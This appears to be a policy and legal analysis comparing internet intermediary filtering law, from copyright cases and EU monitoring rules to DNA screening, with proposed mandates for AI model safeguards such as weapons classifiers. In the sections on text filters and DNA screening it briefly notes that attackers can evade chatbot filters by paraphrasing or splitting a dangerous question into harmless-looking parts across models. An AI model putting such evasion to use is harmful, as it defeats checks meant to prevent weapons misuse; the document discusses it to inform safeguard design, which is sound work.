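Record companies tried to hold Cox Communications, an internet access provider, responsible for customers it knew were infringing copyright. Cox had kept serving some subscribers after repeated notices about their accounts, and the companies won a $1 billion jury verdict, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). An appeals court ordered a new decision on damages but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement.

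The Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026. It held that a provider contributes to infringement only if it intends its service to be used for that purpose, which a copyright owner can show by proving that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing nothing was not enough. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, Cox had done neither of the two things that show intent, because internet access has substantial lawful uses. Seven justices joined the majority opinion, while Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result (Schmitz, 2026, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*).

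The decision weakens part of section 512. Access providers had a reason to disconnect repeat infringers because they could otherwise lose their safe harbour, but a provider that is not liable has much less need of one. The ruling interprets copyright law rather than the Constitution, so Congress could still pass a law that requires disconnection. It also covers only contributory liability, so a platform that profits from infringement it could stop may still be liable on other grounds.

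### How Pennsylvania blocked a million innocent sites

In 2002, Pennsylvania passed a law that made access providers block child pornography identified by the state. The attorney general's office mostly sent providers informal notices, without a court order. Quimbee's *Center for Democracy and Technology v. Pappert* notes that providers could comply by refusing to look up the site's domain name, blocking the exact address of a page, or blocking all traffic to the server's numerical internet (IP) address.

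Blocking exact page addresses was the most precise method, but it would have required providers to inspect their customers' web requests, and most did not have the equipment. Many therefore blocked IP addresses instead. CDT, one of the organisations that challenged the law, explains in *The Pennsylvania ISP Liability Law* that web hosting companies often put many unrelated sites behind one IP address, so blocking one site also blocks the others. eWeek's *Innocent Web Sites Shut Down* describes how a Pennsylvania community centre lost its site this way. Its webmaster found out only when a county supervisor complained that he could not find some information.

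A federal judge struck down the Pennsylvania law in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (DuBois, 2004), partly on free speech grounds. The state had targeted fewer than 400 sites, but providers also blocked more than 1.1 million innocent ones, at least 2,700 for every target. The ACLU, which also challenged the law, adds in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pennsylvania Law* that child pornography remained available online throughout.

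The errors came from the blocking method, so the result would have been much the same even if the state's list had been perfectly accurate. The law punished providers that left a listed site accessible but not those that blocked too much, so they had little reason to pay for a more precise tool. Overblocking of this kind still happens. In 2025, Spanish access providers acting under a court order obtained by the football league LaLiga blocked shared IP addresses during matches and made many unrelated sites unreachable.

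### The EU's ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids EU governments from imposing a general monitoring duty, under which a company would have to watch everything its users send or store. The rule dates from a 2000 directive. Platforms still lose their immunity for users' illegal content if they know about it and do not act promptly. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has defined the limits of the ban in four main judgments.

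| Judgment | What the company had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Scarlet Extended* (2011) | An access provider had to filter all its customers' traffic for copyrighted music | Unlawful |
| *Netlog* (2012) | A social network had to filter everything its users stored | Unlawful |
| *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019) | Facebook had to remove copies of a post that a court had found unlawful | Lawful within limits |
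| *Poland v Parliament* (2022) | Large platforms had to try to block works that copyright owners had identified | Lawful with safeguards |

In *Scarlet Extended*, a Belgian music rights society wanted a filter that would apply to every customer, for an unlimited time and at the provider's expense. The court objected to the cost as well as the monitoring. It also found that the filter would process customers' personal data and might block lawful files, because it could not reliably distinguish lawful uses of a work from unlawful ones. *Netlog* applied the same reasoning to a platform that stores users' material.

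Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, asked for a narrower order. A Facebook user had called her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf", and Austrian courts found the post unlawful. The Court of Justice held that a court can order a platform to remove identical posts by anyone, and also "equivalent" posts that convey essentially the same message. But the equivalent posts must be similar enough to the original for software to find them without the platform making its own legal assessment.

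Facebook's software still has to compare a great many posts with the banned one, so a "specific" duty under this judgment limits what a filter looks for but not how many people's posts it checks. Critics also worry about context, because a filter for identical words cannot easily recognise when a journalist is quoting the insult to report on the case.

#### The conditions for upload filters

The EU's 2019 copyright directive goes further, because it makes large video and file-sharing platforms liable for users' uploads unless they make "best efforts" to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Poland argued that platforms receiving huge numbers of uploads could comply only by filtering them before publication. The Court of Justice agreed, and accepted that this restricts freedom of expression. It nevertheless upheld the duty because of six safeguards:

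1. The filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. A filter that can't do this is not allowed.
2. Users must remain free to quote, criticise, review and parody, and the platform must tell them so.
3. The platform has to act only on works for which the owner has supplied the relevant and necessary information.
4. The platform does not have to block material if it would need to make an independent assessment to decide whether that material is unlawful.
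5. Users must have a quick and effective complaint procedure with human review, and access to an out-of-court body and the courts.
6. The European Commission must consult the parties affected and issue guidance that balances their rights.

The first condition is the hardest to apply, because the court did not say how many mistakes are too many. A filter can recognise thirty seconds of a song in a video, but it cannot easily tell whether the video is a review or an unauthorised copy. German law addresses part of this problem with arbitrary limits that software can apply. It presumes that certain short extracts, such as up to 15 seconds of film or sound or 160 characters of text, are lawful when users combine them with other content. Platforms generally keep these uploads online while they deal with any complaint.

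### How hash matching recognises a known file

Filters work best when they only have to recognise something a person has already judged. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* describes hash matching, the usual method. Software converts a known image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and stores the hash in a database, so the platform does not need to keep the image itself. The software then compares the hash of each new upload with those in the database.

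A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so an offender could avoid detection by saving the picture at a slightly different size. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the image looks similar. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and compares 64 pairs of neighbouring squares, recording a one or a zero for each pair depending on which square is brighter. A resized copy might differ from the original in three of the 64 digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The platform could treat ten or fewer differences as a match.

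The number of entries in the database affects the error rate. Suppose the hashes of unrelated pictures behave like series of coin tosses:

- Chance that an innocent picture matches one given entry: about 1 in 100 million
- Chance that it matches at least one of a million entries: about 1 in 100

A 1% error rate would be far too high for a platform with a billion uploads a day, so real systems use longer hashes or stricter matching limits. Hany Farid has put the error rate of PhotoDNA, the best-known system for detecting abuse images, at about one in 50 billion. He helped Microsoft develop the system, so the estimate is not independent. It also covers only mistaken matches, not lawful images wrongly added to the database.

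New material has no stored hash to match. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* points out that generative AI widens this gap, because it can quickly produce altered or entirely new images that existing databases do not contain. To find them, a platform needs a classifier that estimates what an image shows. Classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching does, and their mistakes are harder to predict.

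Some material is illegal only in context. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. The software may have correctly identified what the pictures showed, but it could not determine why he had taken them. Detecting grooming is even harder, because a harmless-looking message can be part of a crime when an adult sends it to a child after weeks of similar messages.

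### Measured errors

YouTube has published some of the most detailed figures on wrongful filtering. Its Content ID system compares uploads with files supplied by copyright owners, and most of its claims direct a video's advertising income to the owner rather than remove the video. YouTube's first *Copyright Transparency Report* counted 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of them and won 60% of the resolved disputes, or about 2.2 million wrong claims (0.3% of the total). The real error rate is probably higher, since many people do not bother to object or are afraid to.

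A notice system can also produce many errors. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample from more than 108 million copyright removal requests, most of them sent by automated systems to Google's web search. About 4% targeted material that clearly was not the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter were questionable for other reasons. A company that complied with every request would have removed a good deal of lawful material, even without running its own filter.

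Meta's estimate for its own moderation is worse. In January 2025, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Kaplan was announcing looser rules, so he had a reason to stress past errors. The figure also covers all kinds of rule-breaking, including hate speech, which even trained people often disagree about.

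Police data show that many reports from companies do not concern a crime. Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office found that about 48% of the roughly 206,000 reports it received in 2024 did not concern a crime under German law. Not all of these were software errors, because the reports follow American rather than German law, and some came from people rather than scans. But each report gave the police information about a person's private messages or files.

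These rates are not directly comparable, because YouTube's figure is the share of claims that were wrong, while the police figures show how many reports proved useful. None of them measures how much illegal material the filters missed. The Digital Services Act now requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but gives them considerable freedom in how they measure it.

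### Scanning private messages in the EU

EU privacy law generally forbids email and chat services from inspecting private messages without users' consent. A temporary exemption introduced in 2021 let them voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament refused to extend it.

The exemption returned in July after the Parliament failed to reject it. According to IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension*, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, but rejection needed an absolute majority of 361. The Parliament then added restrictions, which the member states accepted. *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection* (Bicer, 2026) reports that the exemption now runs until 3 April 2028.

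Scanning under this exemption remains voluntary, and a person must check each suspected case before the company reports it, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*. The exemption no longer covers end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. It also rules out client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it.

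The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since 2022. Mondaq's *Chat Control* describes the Commission's original proposal, which would have let a court or independent authority order services, including encrypted ones, to scan their users' messages. An order could have lasted up to 24 months for abuse images and 12 months for grooming. Member states could not agree on this, and in October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council, which represents their governments, proposed dropping compulsory scanning and making the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent.

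The Council and the Commission prefer permanent voluntary scanning, which can cover every user of a service. The Parliament would make scanning compulsory, but only for suspects and with a judge's approval (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The Parliament's version is closer to the Court of Justice's case law, because each order would specify whom the company must monitor. The Council argues that voluntary scanning helps to identify offenders and rescue victims, some of whom police would not find if scanning were limited to people they already suspected.

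As of 2 December 2026, the negotiators aimed to finish on 8 December but were far from certain to succeed, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The package under discussion combined voluntary scanning with broader compulsory orders, and the Irish presidency had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called the package "ridiculous" because its targeted measures would supplement mass surveillance instead of replacing it.

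More than 600 scientists from 34 countries also wrote to the negotiators that no current technology detects abuse material reliably enough, even when the images are already known. That is hard to reconcile with Farid's estimate for PhotoDNA, although outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because the algorithm is secret. In 2021, researchers needed only days to make two different pictures with the same hash under NeuralHash, which Apple had designed for scanning on phones. The scientists' objection is much stronger for new images and grooming, where no list of known files exists.

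### Technology notices in the United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom send a "technology notice" to a social media, messaging or search service. A notice can require the service to use an accredited tool to find child sexual abuse material in public posts and private messages, or terrorist content in public posts only (Ofcom, 2026). For abuse material, Ofcom can instead require the service to use its best endeavours to develop or obtain a suitable tool.

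Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must get a report from an outside expert, warn the company, consider its response and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. The Act does not exempt encrypted services, though the government said in 2023 that Ofcom would require a tool only where using it was technically feasible. Ofcom's consultation on the power received more than 800 responses, 782 of them through a campaign in support of end-to-end encryption.

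Ofcom cannot use the power yet. The UK government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, but Ofcom or a body it appoints must still set up an accreditation process and approve tools that meet the standards.

The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) shows how the regulator wanted to measure accuracy. Developers answer questions on topics including test results, bias and resistance to attack, and assessors give each answer five points, one point or none, based on the strength of the evidence. A tool needs at least 80% of the available points for its performance measurements, 40% for every other objective, and 60% both overall and in each of four broad areas. If the performance section has five questions, a developer could score nothing on one of them and still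 pass.

Developers have to measure their tools' false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum, unlike the Chinese standard for chatbots. A fixed limit would be hard to choose, because a rate tolerable on a small forum could produce thousands of false accusations a day on a large messaging service. Ofcom would consider the particular service separately before issuing a notice. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom also rejected mandatory independent testing, so accreditation could depend heavily on the developers' own evidence.

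Ofcom has moved faster with its ordinary codes of practice. Since 7 April 2026, social media and messaging services have had to report any abuse material they detect to the National Crime Agency, according to a timetable that Ofcom updated in July. By late November, Ofcom had opened two investigations into companies suspected of failing to use hash matching against intimate images shared without consent.

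Ofcom also announced in November that all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms will have to use automated tools to look for previously unknown abuse material, as LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* reports. Ofcom expects the duty to begin in early 2027 if Parliament approves it. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom is considering whether to specify the technologies that some services must use, and plans to consult on this next year.

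## How AI controls compare with intermediary filtering

The filtering rules for platforms and access providers concern material that users made, but an AI model's answers are written by the model provider's own system. The provider therefore has a much weaker claim than a platform to the legal immunities for carriers of other people's material. A cloud provider that only rents out chips has a stronger claim, because it is closer to an access provider or a web host.

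### New text in a private exchange

Hash matching compares an upload with known files, but a safety classifier has to estimate what someone could do with new text. Matching could help with the small part of the problem where a model might reproduce known text word for word, such as a published virus genome or a known manual, but an attacker can ask for a paraphrase, which would not match.

Victims and copyright owners can see a post on a public platform and ask the platform to remove it, which stops more people from seeing it. Normally only the user sees a chatbot's answer, so no outsider can ask for its removal, and deleting it after the user has read it achieves nothing. A model provider therefore has to act before the answer is complete, or act against the account later.

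The service is closer to private messaging in this respect, and EU governments have failed for years to agree on compulsory scanning of private messages. The objection that scanning weakens end-to-end encryption applies less to API filters, because a model normally has to process the prompt as readable text. The loss of privacy may still be serious, because people tell chatbots things they would not message to a friend.

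Far fewer companies would have to comply with AI controls than with intermediary filtering rules. Britain's online safety law covers more than 100,000 services, by Ofcom's estimate. The EU's strictest tier for platforms and search engines has 28, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. There are even fewer frontier developers, so a regulator could have experts test each one's safeguards by attacking them, which it could not do for every web forum. That advantage shrinks if the duty also covers app builders and resellers.

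In the United States, an uploader can contest a copyright removal, but an AI user whose prompt is wrongly refused seems to have no comparable formal right. The user usually loses less than an uploader would, since they can rephrase the question or try another model. The loss is much larger for a chemist whose ordinary work triggers the filter every day, or for an app builder whose product stops working because the provider has closed its account.

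### Hosts and manufacturers

A company that rents out chips does not choose what its customers do with them. Like the Pennsylvania access providers, it has only blunt tools for stopping one customer's unlawful activity. EU lawmakers have already accepted that such companies need separate treatment, excluding business-to-business cloud services from the upload duties in the 2019 copyright directive.

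A model provider designs, trains and sells the system that writes the answer, so it looks more like a manufacturer, or perhaps a publisher, than an intermediary. American plaintiffs have preferred the comparison with manufacturers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide after his conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that product liability law did not apply because its chatbot was a service. According to *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, the court rejected this argument early in the case, pointing to alleged design defects such as the lack of age confirmation.

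A California judge made a similar distinction in June 2026 when refusing to overturn a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a young user. The judge found evidence that Instagram's design features harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

That reasoning fits a missing age check better than a missing weapons filter. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the harm comes from the content of the answer. A plaintiff could call the lack of a filter a design defect, but a court would have to examine the content to decide the case. For a platform, that would raise the question of section 230 immunity, which a model provider may not have.

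### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 immunity covers only information from "another information content provider". A company that helps create the information is at least partly a content provider itself. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the section, agrees with the view that it does not protect a company from claims over its own chatbot's output, according to Reason.

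The main argument for immunity is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this argument should fail when the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has already encountered. If rearrangement were enough, newspapers could claim the same immunity for their own articles.

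Trial courts have separated AI that sorts other people's posts from AI that writes. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, which argues for extending section 230 to generative AI platforms, cites a 2024 ruling that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In March 2026, the same federal court rejected Meta's section 230 defence in *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers had advertised worthless investments on Facebook, and the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests the ruling could mean that section 230 does not cover anything new that a model produces. The court later dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the claims, so Meta did not need to appeal the section 230 ruling.

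AI companies have avoided a definitive ruling on section 230 immunity. Character.AI did not raise section 230 when it defended its chatbots in court, according to Fortune (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that defendants see little reason to risk an adverse precedent when they can win on other grounds, for instance by arguing that no reasonable reader would take the output as fact. An appeal may also take longer now, because in August 2026 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a company cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal of section 230 immunity (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

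Whether Section 230 protects a cloud company depends on what the company does. The law covers hosting services as well as social networks, so a company that only stores or transmits a customer's material has a good claim to immunity. A marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock is harder to classify. Amazon could argue that Anthropic, as the maker of the model, is the "other" content provider. A plaintiff could answer that Amazon's own machines generated the text. No court appears to have decided the question.

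Section 230 immunity doesn't prevent Congress from requiring a filter, because one federal statute can't stop Congress from passing another. It does limit private lawsuits, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. A state could probably hold a model provider liable for dangerous answers, but penalising a web host for a customer's material would conflict with section 230.

### The Digital Services Act and AI services

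On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of that function and pay for independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT in a chat window that does not necessarily search the web, and that the decision leaves the status of this chat function open. They think the risk assessment might still cover it as a "related system".

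Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the designation that a service should be classified by what it does for its users, and that one which synthesises answers still qualifies as a search engine. Critics of a broad reading could object that ChatGPT composes an answer instead of returning links as a search engine does.

It is less clear whether the DSA's ban on general monitoring protects AI companies. The ban covers information that intermediaries transmit or store, and the DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provides. An answer composed by OpenAI's model does not fit that description well, so the ban probably does not cover a duty to filter answers. Prompts fit better because they come from users and the company may keep them for weeks. OpenAI could argue that a duty to scan all prompts is general monitoring, at least for its search function. The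 AI Act does not settle the matter because it does not affect the DSA's liability chapter, which contains the ban.

The DSA's recitals name cloud computing as an example of hosting, so a national law could not make a cloud provider inspect every customer's files. Identity checks and records of chip-hours seem permissible because they don't involve looking at stored information. A duty to analyse every customer's network traffic and power use for signs of unlawful training is harder to judge. A provider could do this without opening a file, but the DSA's ban on general monitoring also covers general duties to look actively for signs of illegal activity.

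### A weapons filter under the upload-filter conditions

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU Court of Justice upheld copyright filters on large platforms because of six safeguards. The table applies the same safeguards to a hypothetical EU law requiring model providers to run a classifier that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

| Condition | Applied to the weapons filter | Would it pass? |
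|---|---|---|
| Distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material | Most questions about toxins are lawful, and some filters deliberately block part of them | Not with a wide safety margin; perhaps with a narrow one |
| Leave lawful uses open and tell users about them | Teaching, medicine and defensive research take the place of quotation and parody | Yes, if the law secures access for these users |
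| Act only on information that others supply | Authorities can list agents and gene sequences, but not every dangerous wording | In part |
| Require no independent assessment by the company | The classifier has to assess every request | No |
| Provide complaints with human review, and access to the courts | A reviewer needs to see the request, so the provider has to keep it | Yes, with some retention |
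| Consult those affected and issue guidance | The Commission can organise this | Yes |

The first condition can't be applied until the law defines what is unlawful. Asking or explaining how nerve agents affect the body is legal almost everywhere. A legislature could define the forbidden help narrowly, for example as practical instructions for producing a listed agent. The classifier would then need to let through nearly everything else on the subject, whereas Fable 5's wide safety margin also blocks lawful requests. A low overall error rate would not fully answer this objection, because the errors mainly affect people who work in chemistry and biology.

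The fourth condition may not apply to AI controls, though it would seem to rule them out if it did. The court derived it from the rule against general monitoring, which protects intermediaries, and a company that filters its own product's answers may not be an intermediary. The court was also balancing expression against copyright, which it said was not an absolute right, and preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason to restrict expression.

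Other parts of the judgment favour users. The court wanted stronger safeguards where an automated process restricts a right, and a "particularly tight legal framework" for any restraint that acts before publication. It would probably uphold a narrow weapons filter with a complaints procedure, and reject one that let providers block whole fields of science as a precaution. The judgment also gives some support to imposing broad duties rather than specifying filters. The judges accepted that it may even be necessary to let companies choose their own measures, so that each can use what suits its resources.

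### Banks and suspicious-activity reports

Heim and colleagues based their scheme for cloud providers partly on banking rules. An American bank must identify its customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, an office of the Treasury, normally within 30 days. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from lawsuits for filing one. FinCEN collects reports from all banks, so investigators can notice a customer who spreads payments among several of them.

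Such a duty can generate millions of reports a year. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, an industry body, published figures from 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an enquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19 banks, the authorities followed up about one alert in 600. That figure probably understates the value of the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and the banks have an interest in lighter duties. But Europol found in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about a tenth of such reports further.

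Banks over-report partly because regulators fine them for missing a criminal but rarely for reporting an innocent customer. A reporting duty on model providers would create the same incentive. Over-reporting would do more damage there because a prompt may describe an illness or an unpublished invention, whereas a payment record shows an amount, a sender and a recipient.

The banking model suits cloud providers better. They can check who owns a customer in almost the same way banks do, and use a compute threshold in place of a money threshold. A central office that received reports from every cloud provider could also add up the usage of a customer that splits its training run among them.

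Less of the bank reporting model applies at the API, where the danger of a request depends on its meaning rather than on an amount. A report filed 30 days later is also little use if the user already has the answer. Two features are still worth copying at the API, which are review of alerts by trained staff before anyone is reported and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Combining reports from different companies, as FinCEN does, could also help, since an attacker can split a task among several companies' models.

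### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of a model provider. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company returns the physical molecule. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company usually compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and looks into the customer before filling, delaying or refusing the order. This lets a laboratory that studies smallpox explain why it needs the sequence, whereas a chatbot might simply refuse its request.

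This screening was voluntary in the United States for more than a decade. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from government guidance in 2010 to a funding condition under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which a Trump order of 2025 then threw into doubt. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the suppliers' duties:

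- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from a supplier that does not screen orders. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department regulate suppliers directly, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, also addresses screening. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Britain is considering compulsory screening, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists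 using AI for bioweapons*.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 supporting compulsory screening of DNA synthesis, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in this policy, since the cost falls mainly on DNA suppliers. The argument for it is still good, because a supplier's check works whichever model designed the sequence.

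In a test of voluntary screening that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Kevin Esvelt, who worked on that test, sees a similar weakness in the new policy. He says someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*). Attackers can use the same method on a chatbot by dividing a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts.

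Screening is also moving from matching DNA sequences against a list towards assessing what they do. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The repaired software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) described an American standard, due on 13 October, that would have required suppliers to identify dangerous sequences by their function, even if they resembled nothing on an official list. The promised guidance had not appeared by early October, and the November policy replaced the framework. NIST will now maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them.

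Three features of DNA screening could carry over to the API. Providers could respond to a flagged request by asking questions about the customer instead of refusing outright, as vetted access already does in part. A public body could verify classifiers and try to defeat them, as NIST is to do with screening software. The government could also require federal agencies and grantees to buy AI services only from providers whose safeguards have passed such a test, without first regulating the whole market. As with DNA, this requirement would not cover providers that sell only to private customers.

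Screening is harder for a model provider than for a DNA supplier. Software can compare a DNA sequence with a known pathogen letter by letter, whereas a user can phrase the same dangerous question to a model in countless ways. A supplier can also hold a doubtful order for several days while it calls the laboratory that placed it. Chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, so such checks are practical only before the provider grants access, or for the few requests important enough to justify a delay.

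## Constitutional limits on compelled filtering and monitoring

The US Constitution restrains governments rather than businesses, so a company can filter its own model as strictly as it likes without raising a constitutional question. A law that requires the filter raises questions under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". No appeals court appears to have decided how either amendment applies to a compelled AI filter, so the best guide is older cases about computer code, social media, pornography and email.

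### Whose speech a filter restricts

A model provider could argue that a model is software and that software is speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also treated source code as protected speech, but said judges could consider what the code does when deciding how much protection it gets.

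Both cases concerned people who wanted to publish code, so they would help a developer that wanted to publish its weights more than one that objected to running a filter. Even for weights, the analogy to code is imperfect, because people don't learn ideas by reading billions of numbers.

The provider has a better argument under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social networks remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content standards to a feed, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles. Anthropic's written list of permitted and forbidden subjects looks like such a standard, so a law that made Anthropic add or remove a subject would arguably change what the company expresses.

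However, a social network chooses among messages that people have written, whereas a provider trains a model and cannot predict the sentences it will produce. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. On that view, a provider that gives its model detailed editorial instructions has a stronger First Amendment claim than one that lets training determine its output.

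In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed either point.

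A user's right to receive a model's output does not depend on whether the model has speech rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the American addressee's rights and did not need to decide whether a foreign government had any. Users also speak through models. Someone who drafts a pamphlet with a chatbot is the pamphlet's author, and a filter that blocks the request burdens that person's speech roughly as a special tax on ink would.

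Some of what AI models do is not speech. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network is acting on a machine, and a law against this needs no more First Amendment justification than a law against burglary. A mandate that stops agents from carrying out cyberattacks is therefore easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that stops chatbots from explaining them. For ordinary questions and answers, the user's First Amendment right seems to be the strongest basis for a challenge, and *Garcia* suggests that a provider could assert it on the user's behalf.

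### Three mandates and the tests they face

Judges apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law that burdens speech only incidentally must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that affects nobody's speech needs only a rational basis.

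| Mandate | If it restricts someone's speech | If it restricts nobody's speech | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse practical help with chemical or biological weapons | Strict scrutiny, or perhaps intermediate | Easily justified | Survives if narrow |
| Refuse to express a political viewpoint | Almost certainly invalid | Hard to imagine, since users have a right to hear political views | Fails |
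| Identify customers | Probably intermediate scrutiny | Easily justified | Survives for large buyers of compute; doubtful for every chatbot user |

The dispute over a weapons filter would begin with *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had required pornographic websites to verify that visitors were adults. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, although the law applied only to sexual content. The majority reasoned that children have no right to such material, that a state can therefore require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see the material.

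A government lawyer could extend the reasoning in *Paxton* to weapons by arguing that nobody has a right to help with mass murder, so a filter that blocks such help burdens a chemistry student only incidentally. But an adult in Texas can still see an age-restricted website after showing identification, while a filter keeps lawful answers from the student altogether. *Paxton* is a closer precedent for vetted access, in which users get the answer after proving who they are.

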